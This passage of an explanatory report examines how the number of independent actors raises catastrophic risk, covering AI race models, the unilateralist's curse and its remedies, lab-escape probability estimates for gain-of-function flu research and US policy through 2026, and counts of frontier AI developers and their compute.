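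A poor protein structure mostly inconveniences other scientists, while a disaster in an AI or virus laboratory could kill the people who caused it. Teams in those laboratories therefore have a stronger reason to be careful than a biologist who rushes a paper. They may also have much more to gain from winning, so the study supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in more dangerous fields.

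### Safety that helps to win

Some precautions make a product better. Customers may prefer an AI system that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak their data, and a laboratory that avoids accidents loses less time to closures. In most of the models, however, safety only slows a team down.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues can include customers' rewards for safety with a small change. Suppose these rewards are large enough that each unit of safety a team cuts raises its score by only half a unit. With no information, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk then falls from 60 to 20 percent for five teams and from 80 to 60 percent for ten. If the rewards made up for all of the score lost to safety, the teams would take full precautions however many there were.

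Competition helps most with faults that customers notice. A precaution against a rare catastrophe brings in few sales if buyers cannot tell which companies have taken it, and a company can skip it for years before anything goes wrong. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability while weakening the precautions that matter most for a dangerous breakthrough.

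## Why more decision-makers make a harmful attempt more likely

In the race models, teams take risks because each would rather win than see a rival win. But adding teams can make a harmful attempt more likely even if nobody cares who wins and everyone wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several agents could take an action alone and must judge whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most of the agents will probably realise this and hold back. But it will still happen if the most optimistic agent overestimates the benefits enough to go ahead, and this is more likely when there are more agents.

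One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought the secrecy did more harm than the spread of the weapon would. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the scientists who made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory had done something that 99 out of 100 colleagues would have chosen not to do.

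### The chance that somebody misjudges

Let V be the true value of an action for the common good, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each agent estimates this value as V + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent then acts wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time.

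In general, if F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, each agent misjudges a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V). With n agents whose errors are independent:

P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − F(−V)^n

This is the formula for at least one success, with a misjudgement in place of a success.

| True value of the action | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
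| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% | almost 100% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

As the group grows, the highest estimate rises further above the truth, and that estimate determines whether anyone acts. This happens even though the agents in this model are unbiased, with errors that average out to zero, and the average of all their estimates becomes more accurate. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

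The curse is weakest for the worst actions, because only a very large error makes them look good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that the risk still approaches certainty as agents are added, unless errors have a maximum size and the action's harm exceeds it. Larger groups also make worse mistakes. Multiplying each probability in the table by the size of the harm gives an expected loss, which is greatest for actions worth −1 with five agents and −2 with a hundred.

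More agents do help when the action is good. If an action is worth +1, a single agent would wrongly pass it up 16 percent of the time, while five agents would all pass it up only about once in 10,000 cases.

### How this differs from a race and from luck

The curse can arise without a prize or rivalry. The action has the same value whoever takes it, so an agent gains nothing by acting before the others, and removing the prize that drives a race would not lower the risk. An agent who was sure that nobody else would ever act would make exactly the same mistake. Tan uses the same name for a different effect, which depends on what a rival might do. In Tan's model, the worse a player expects a disaster to be, the more reason it has to deploy first if it thinks its own AI would be safer than the rival's.

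The calculations about research treated every team as trying, with luck deciding which ones succeed. In the unilateralist's curse, the action works whenever someone takes it, and the agents differ only in whether they think it wise. A real experiment can involve both the chance that a laboratory misjudges it and the chance that it succeeds. Suppose ten laboratories could each run a harmful experiment that would succeed one time in ten. If all of them tried, the chance of at least one success would be 65 percent. If each tried only when it misjudged the experiment, which happens 16 percent of the time, the chance would be 15 percent. Better judgement can therefore reduce the risk even if the experiment is no harder to carry out.

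### Remedies and what they require

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that an agent who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe several ways to follow it. The table compares some of them for five agents with the same errors as before.

| Rule | A harmful action (−1) goes ahead | A good action (+1) goes ahead |
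|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each agent acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The agents average their estimates and act on the result | 1% | 99% |

The most direct remedy is deliberation, in which the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. It works best in the table because combining the agents' estimates partly cancels their errors. But the agents have to know who the others are and have time to talk, and they may still disagree afterwards. Deliberation can also be dangerous. For example, scientists deciding whether to reveal how to make a virus more contagious can't consult widely without revealing it.

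Agents can raise their bar for acting without communicating. Each can ask what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, just as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. If the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best bar is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. To set this bar, agents need to know roughly how many others could act, how large everyone's errors tend to be and how often such actions are good. The others also have to use the same bar. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, because real decisions seldom come with values on a single scale.

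The agents can also defer to a group procedure while keeping their own opinions. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's excess tendency to act, but the decision would then depend on one person's judgment, which could be wrong. A majority vote is much better if the agents can organise one and will accept the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. If a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine one and act only if the majority would probably approve.

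A vote on whether to take an action can lean too far towards approval if only agents with the means to take it can vote. Others may have judged the action harmful years ago and therefore never acquired the means. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the country with the most favourable view of the action can still allow it.

Agents can also reduce the errors themselves. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns to protect AI systems that might have morally significant mental states, gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a difficult question. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 65 percent. If critics inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent. The essay also considers actions that need two willing agents. With ten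 agents and an action worth −1, requiring a second agent lowers the risk that it is taken from 82 to 49 percent, and requiring a third lowers it to 20 percent.

### When one agent can block a good action

Requiring everyone to agree creates the same problem in reverse, as Armstrong (2012) describes in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. The most pessimistic agent would then decide the outcome. If all five agents had to approve, an action worth −1 would almost never go ahead, but an action worth +1 would be blocked 58 percent of the time because at least one agent would wrongly think it harmful.

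When each decision-maker has a veto, adding more of them also makes it more likely that a good action is blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good. Similarly, if every member of a board reviewing dangerous research has a veto, a large board will block more good projects than a small one, just as a larger number of laboratories will start more harmful projects.

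### When the agents share their evidence

The risks in the tables are too high if the agents rely on the same data or advisers, because their errors then tend to coincide. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten agents takes an action worth −1 falls from 82 to 54 percent. With a hundred agents, it falls from almost 100 to 84 percent. If all the agents made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16 percent however many there were.

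But shared errors also make voting less useful, because a majority can rely on the same mistaken report. With five agents, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the chance that at least one acts on its own from 58 to 41 percent, but raises the chance that a majority wrongly approves from 3 to 11 percent. One forum commenter imagined that 90 percent of a population took its opinion on some question from a single guru. Acting on the guru's view would look like following a broad consensus, although only one person had made the judgement. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming opinions independently but combining them before doing anything important.

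### Whether people correct for the curse

The basic model assumes naive agents who act on their own estimates without considering why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a rational agent would recognise that its choice affects the outcome only if all the others hold back, and that their holding back is evidence that the action is harmful. However, if everyone reasoned this way and always held back, their inaction would reveal nothing about their opinions, and an agent with a favourable impression would again have a reason to act. In the resulting equilibrium, agents with favourable impressions act only some of the time.

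In the essay's example, 15 agents each have a 75 percent chance of judging an action correctly, and the action is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad and the agents are naive, meaning they act whenever their own impression is favourable, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will take it. Rational agents would act on a favourable impression only about 15 percent of the time, which lowers that chance to 43 percent, and adding more of them hardly changes it. If the action is good, there is an 18 percent chance that none of them will take it. A majority vote would do far better, with less than a 2 percent chance of error whether the action is good or bad.

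Experiments suggest that people correct only partly for the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants usually acted too often, because they went ahead when their own information gave them only a slight reason to. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

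In one of the experiments, a group opened the first of two boxes unless at least one member insisted on the second. Each member had a private clue about which box held a reward. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's simulation based on this game, approximates the results with a simple rule. Under this rule, when rewards are small, the average confidence people require before insisting rises from about 76 percent in a group of three to 77 percent in a group of fifty, while the best threshold rises from about 75 to 97 percent. If the rule is right, people are about as cautious as they should be in a very small group but barely become more cautious as the group grows.

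### Institutions and the historical record

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. International negotiations, though designed for other purposes, make countries share their information and estimates. Armstrong therefore expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies.

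Armstrong adds that rare disasters leave little data, so people's estimates of them depend heavily on their models and can differ widely. The reassuring figures for very harmful actions may therefore not hold. At a true value of −3, the chance that at least one of a hundred agents misjudges the action is 13 percent if the standard deviation of their errors is 1, and 99.9 percent if it is 2.

Hornbein (2020) makes a more hostile criticism in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. The essay lists people whose independent action did great good, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein would rather opponents of a dangerous project argue from its specific harms. Hornbein also thinks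 that in fields where caution is most important, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

Some of these examples fall outside the model. Tubman's opponents wanted to preserve slavery, rather than sharing her goals and misjudging how to achieve them. Another reply in the discussion of the essay was that earlier inventions mostly changed when something happened, while some new ones could do permanent damage, so past successes would be a poor guide. A further commenter objected that people in every age could have said this about their own time.

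Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress despite opposition from most of their contemporaries. In the 2013 version, they call it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. One possible explanation is that people remember successes better than failures. Another is that earlier scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action.

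The principle could do harm if people are still too deferential. Suppose five agents already act only if their estimates exceed 1. An action worth +1 would then go ahead 97 percent of the time. If they also followed advice to raise their bar by 1, it would go ahead only 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science now has little bias against independent action, because scientists win honours for being original and first, but they don't measure the bias.

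## Gain-of-function research: the calculation applied to laboratories

Virologists and biosecurity researchers have argued for years over this same calculation, using accident records instead of invented numbers. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread readily between people. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different type of experiment. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, but both appeared in 2012.

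Such work is gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Two teams have already made this breakthrough, so the remaining danger is an escape, in which a worker catches the virus and carries it outside. Each laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year) is another chance for an escape, so p is now the probability of an escape per laboratory-year.

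### A rate based on four infections

The best-known estimate comes from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby. They started from US laboratories that handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal rules. Between 2004 and 2010, an average of 292 such laboratories were registered, or 2,044 laboratory-years in total. Four infections occurred in the laboratories working at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the second-highest of four containment levels. Dividing 4 by 2,044 gives a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

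An infected worker might recover without infecting anyone else. One simulation of an accidental infection with a transmissible flu virus put the chance that the virus would spread widely at 10 to 20 percent, and simpler models gave 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying 0.2 percent by 5 to 60 percent gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance that one laboratory-year starts a pandemic. Over a thousand laboratory-years, the risk of at least one pandemic is 10 percent at the lower figure and 63 percent at the higher one.

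Because this rate is based on only four infections, chance could have made it too high or too low, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the BSL-3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about once every ten years, roughly fifty times the select-agent rate.

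They estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and the journal later published an erratum to the death tolls. They assumed that 24 to 38 percent of a world population of 7 billion would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The mistake doesn't affect the probabilities.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why the estimate might be too high. Most of this work takes place in BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions, staff can be vaccinated or take antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The estimate might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, whose infections the calculation leaves out, and because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

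### Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, argued that such averages are a poor guide to the risk at his laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. Only trained and experienced staff can enter, and they handle animals in pairs. All experiments take place inside closed cabinets and isolators, and the workers wear masks and have been vaccinated against H5N1. He estimated the risk of infection at one in ten million per worker per year. With ten workers, the risk is one in a million per laboratory-year, 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2 percent. He estimated the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on at about one in 100,000.

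No accident record could confirm a rate that low. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that US select-agent laboratories had reported no accidental infections with viruses between 2004 and 2010. But a record of no infections over N laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3/N, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance (e^(−3)) of seeing none. The record covered 2,044 laboratory-years, and even if all of them had involved viruses, the true rate could have been as high as 0.15 percent per laboratory-year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million laboratory-years without an infection.

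Fouchier's figure therefore depends on how much each precaution reduces the risk and on whether the precautions fail independently. Suppose three precautions each fail one time in a hundred, and an infection requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, that happens one time in a million. But if a shared cause, such as an exhausted worker who skips several steps, defeats all three one time in a thousand, the risk is a thousand times higher. Shared causes between precautions raise the risk, unlike shared causes between teams.

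### From one laboratory to thirty

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, objected that Fouchier had considered only one laboratory. In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, he applied the at-least-one formula to the whole "research enterprise", assuming ten years of work at 30 laboratories, twice the number then affected by a pause in US funding. He compared three rates: 0.2 percent, from the select-agent data; 0.02 percent, his guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions; and Fouchier's one in a million. The table adds a column for six laboratories.

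| Chance of an escape per laboratory-year | One laboratory, 10 years | Six laboratories, 10 years | Thirty laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (select-agent data) | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for rigorous precautions) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.03% |

Klotz argued that even the lowest figure was unacceptable. He assumed a 10 percent chance that an escape would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. At Fouchier's rate, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths over the decade, or 14 a year for each laboratory. Klotz wrote that no board that reviews research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year.

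In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier answered that just over a handful of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions. He also objected that Klotz had given no reason for replacing Fouchier's figure for onward spread with 10 percent, and that 140 million deaths was inconsistent with past flu pandemics. Using Fouchier's figure for onward spread and keeping Klotz's other numbers reduces the expected toll from 4,200 deaths to less than one.

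Fouchier assumed that the extra precautions cut infections at least tenfold, but conceded that this assumption needed further analysis. He also conceded that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses and that safety equipment could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory.

They disagree least about the number of laboratories. Their counts of six and thirty differ by a factor of five, while their estimates of the escape rate differ by a factor of up to 2,000 and of the chance of onward spread by a factor of 10,000. Better evidence about either of those would narrow the range of risk estimates far more than an exact count of laboratories. But Klotz was right that, for any given escape rate, the risk to the public comes from all the laboratories together. Thirty laboratories as safe as Fouchier's are about thirty times as likely to have an escape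 as his alone.

Klotz returned to the rate in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Fouchier had objected that past accidents involved other pathogens and laboratories with fewer precautions. Klotz found that human error caused 67 percent of the incidents with potential exposures in BSL-3 laboratories in one set of federal records and 79.3 percent in another, and argued that such errors are mostly independent of the pathogen. This answers the objection about pathogens but not the one about precautions, since working in pairs and using sealed cabinets are partly meant to catch human errors. In a manuscript from the same year, Klotz (2019) put the chance that an escaped virus would seed a pandemic at 5 to 40 percent, but added that nobody knows how virulent or transmissible these viruses would be in people.

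### Checking the earlier estimates

Klotz had been making calculations of this kind since 2012 with the science journalist Edward Sylvester. In *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, Klotz reported an 80 percent chance that a potential pandemic pathogen would escape from at least one of 42 laboratories within 12.8 years. That is 538 laboratory-years, so the formula implies a rate of about 0.3 percent per laboratory-year. Undark, a science magazine, cites another of his figures from 2012, a 50 percent chance within five and a half years, which implies the same rate for 42 laboratories. The chance over 12.8 years falls to 66 percent at the later rate of 0.2 percent, and to 0.05 percent at Fouchier's rate. At the 0.2 percent rate, reaching 80 percent takes 19 years. Klotz now calls the 2012 results out of date.

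*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) calculates an 18 percent chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years, if each laboratory has a 0.2 percent chance of an escape per year. In its worst case, the yearly chance is 2.4 percent, and the chance of at least one escape rises to 91 percent. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied that 91 percent by a 30 percent chance that an escape starts a pandemic, which gives a 27 percent chance of a pandemic.

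The last step understates the worst case because it counts at most one escape. If each laboratory has a 2.4 percent chance of an escape per year, a hundred laboratory-years produce 2.4 escapes on average, each with its own 30 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Counting every escape raises the chance of a pandemic from 27 to 51 percent.

The 2.4 percent figure is a weak basis for a forecast about influenza. It comes from a government risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an infection from a release of foot-and-mouth virus at about 70 percent over 50 years. That virus spreads among livestock, not people. The Department of Homeland Security later revised the 70 percent to 0.11 percent, which is about a thousand times lower per year. That gap is almost as large as the one between Fouchier and his critics. A National Research Council committee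 criticised the revision for optimistic assumptions about human error and for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made the most detailed assessment, and put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research of this kind at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) extends this estimate to the whole world by assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives a risk of 0.008 to 0.4 percent a year from accidents alone, which the paper doubles to include deliberate misuse. With a 10 percent chance of onward spread, Klotz's thirty laboratories would have a risk of 0.6 percent a year at his highest rate and 0.06 percent at his middle one. His middle figure is well within the worldwide range for accidents, and his highest is somewhat above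 it.

### Whether every laboratory has the same rate

A laboratory that leads in research may well be the safest one in the field, so the laboratory most likely to make a discovery is not necessarily the one most likely to have an escape. Suppose 29 of Klotz's 30 laboratories matched Fouchier's escape rate and one had the ordinary rate of 0.2 percent a year. The chance of an escape in ten years would be about 2 percent, and the ordinary laboratory would account for almost 99 percent of it.

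Accident rates probably differ a good deal between laboratories. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby mention accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. In their 2014 article, they expected the prestige of this work to attract less experienced laboratories, which would raise the average accident rate as well as the number of laboratories. Fouchier stated that all the laboratories then in the field were careful, but less experienced ones could still join later.

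If the laboratories do share one rate, uncertainty about it lowers the total risk somewhat, as in the earlier examples. The chance of at least one escape in ten years would be 17 percent if each of Klotz's three rates were equally likely to be the true one for all 30 laboratories, compared with 20 percent if every laboratory were known to have the average of the three rates.

A single mistake can also expose many laboratories. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier sent thousands of laboratories around the world quality-testing kits that contained H2N2, the type of flu that caused the 1957 pandemic. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* reports no evidence of infection among the German workers tested, but the study was small, and it describes the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory as unknown.

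### Whether accidents grow with the number of laboratories

If every laboratory-year carries the same risk, twice as many laboratories should produce about twice as many accidents. Testing this requires a count of laboratories and a count of accidents over the same period, and both counts are incomplete. The Global BioLabs project counted 51 operating laboratories at BSL-4, the highest biosafety level, in 2023, and 18 more planned or under construction. But most gain-of-function work on flu takes place at BSL-3, and BSL-3 laboratories are much harder to count. Klotz and Sylvester asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the number of BSL-3 laboratories in its select-agent data and did not get it.

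Blacksell and colleagues (2023) reviewed published reports of laboratory accidents from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people infected at work, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories. A single type of *Salmonella*, common in teaching laboratories, caused about half of the infections, so the total is weak evidence about high-containment work. Many infections also go unreported in journals and newspapers, and nobody knows how many laboratory-years the published reports cover.

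Changes in reporting rules make accident trends harder to interpret. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) currently requires incident reports for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending its rules to natural pathogens that cause human disease and requiring reports of all incidents at BSL-3 and BSL-4. If the proposal is adopted, the number of reported accidents could rise sharply without any change in safety. After a few years, though, the new records would provide a much better basis for estimating p.

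Forecasters can estimate the risk from the total volume of research instead of counting laboratories. Suppose this volume grows by 2.5 percent a year. The next ten years will then contain 28 percent as much research as all previous years combined. Klotz and Sylvester include the 1977 flu pandemic among outbreaks that began in laboratories, though the leading explanation is a vaccine trial. If that was the only accidental pandemic so far, and every unit of research is equally dangerous, we would expect 0.28 accidental pandemics in the next ten years, which gives a 24 percent chance of at least one. If COVID-19 also came from a laboratory, which is disputed, the chance is 43 percent.

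A rate based on one or two events is very uncertain, and this can be included in the forecast. Suppose the rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve for an unknown rate, whose average matches the record and whose spread reflects k past events. Then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (past research/(past + future research))^k

This gives 22 percent for one past pandemic and 39 percent for two. Because so few events are known, a common convention is to add half an event to the record, which raises the figures to 31 and 46 percent. The choice of convention therefore matters more than the uncertainty about the rate.

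These percentages are much higher than Gryphon's, partly because they cover every kind of research accident rather than a few flu experiments. They also assume that research has not become safer. With 2.5 percent annual growth, the world has done about 2.4 times as much research since 1977 as in all the years before that. At the earlier rate, we would expect 2.4 more accidental pandemics, but there have been none, or one if COVID-19 counts. This is weak evidence that accidents have grown more slowly than research. A rate measured just after an accident also tends to be too high.

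### American rules from 2012 to 2026

The first pause was voluntary. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day halt on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how they extended the pause and ended it after a year. The agreement was feasible partly because so few laboratories did this work.

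In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 affected projects, out of more than 250 that NIH was funding on these viruses. New rules for deciding whether to fund similar experiments followed in December 2017, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

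An executive order of May 2025 suspended federally funded work again, and a stricter policy replaced the earlier rules in 2026. The policy is dated 20 July (United States Government, 2026), and NIH announced it on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating one that has died out. The ban can apply to any pathogen, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

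A new independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban before they can receive federal money. Scientists must certify whether their work is affected, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the proposals certified as unaffected. An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

The ban doesn't apply to research paid for entirely by private sponsors. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must identify and report such work, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation. The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires adequate oversight in other countries, but laboratories abroad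 can continue with other funding.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of the research is American. If so, ending all American research would cut the world's accident risk by only about a quarter. If a third of that work moved abroad to laboratories with three times the escape rate, the risk would not fall at all.

Infectious-disease specialists mostly object to the loss of useful research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which said the policy would hamper the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-prevention director Shahbaz Salehi argued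 that preventing outbreaks requires studying the most threatening pathogens, and the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill.

Others worry about the wording. Lipsitch has long supported stricter controls, but in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". According to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Stopping such projects, however many, would do little to prevent an accidental pandemic.

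The benefits could in principle outweigh the risk. The twentieth century had three natural flu pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, so the chance of one starting in any given year was about 3 percent. A research programme with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of starting an equally severe pandemic would have to prevent one natural pandemic in thirty to offset that risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that such experiments can prevent that many, since nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. They add that the benefits should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer research, such as work on better vaccines.

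## How many AI teams there are and how independent they are

Klotz and Fouchier agreed on what a virus laboratory was, but people who count AI teams mean different things by an attempt, so their counts vary much more. Only about five companies have the computing power of a leading developer, at least a dozen have trained a model close to the scale of GPT-4, and nobody knows how many groups are looking for a better way to build AI.

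### What counts as an attempt

An attempt could be a frontier training run, in which a developer trains a model with about as much compute as anyone has used so far. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier runs are the right thing to count if the danger comes from AI more capable than any existing system, such as AI that designs its own successors.

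An attempt could also be a smaller training run that reaches a level the leading team passed some time ago. If AI at that level can do great harm, such as by breaking into computer networks, each such run gives another team a dangerous system. These runs become more common as training gets cheaper.

Searching for a new method also counts as an attempt. A university group or a start-up with a few dozen chips might find a way to build AI without a huge training run. Such groups don't have to announce themselves, so n is unknown and could be in the thousands.

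### Models, developers and chips

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed certain levels of training compute. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models above 10²⁵. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

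| Training compute | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The research group Epoch AI made a similar forecast a month later in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in the low scenario and 80 in the high scenario. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their fairly close agreement is not independent confirmation of either one.

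There are far fewer teams than models. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By mid-2025 it had 33 models from 12 developers, and 19 of those models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

The number of models above any fixed level grows quickly, but the number close to the frontier hardly changes because the frontier moves too. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year (range 6 to 35) to come within a factor of ten of the largest. In their data, this group used about 90 percent of training compute in 2023.

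Counts of smaller models are less complete. Only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). By May 2025 at least 324 probably did, but only 156 were notable enough for Epoch's forecast. The forecast also leaves out models made by training an existing model further, some of which could matter in their own right.

Chip use is one measure of how evenly matched the leading AI companies are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for the top two overlap, so Google DeepMind may have been the leader. If a developer's chance of a breakthrough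 were proportional to its chips, the leader would account for 28 percent of the five companies' combined hazard. The second-ranked developer would have about 90 percent of the leader's hazard, a smaller drop than in any of the earlier rank examples.

Other developers have far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

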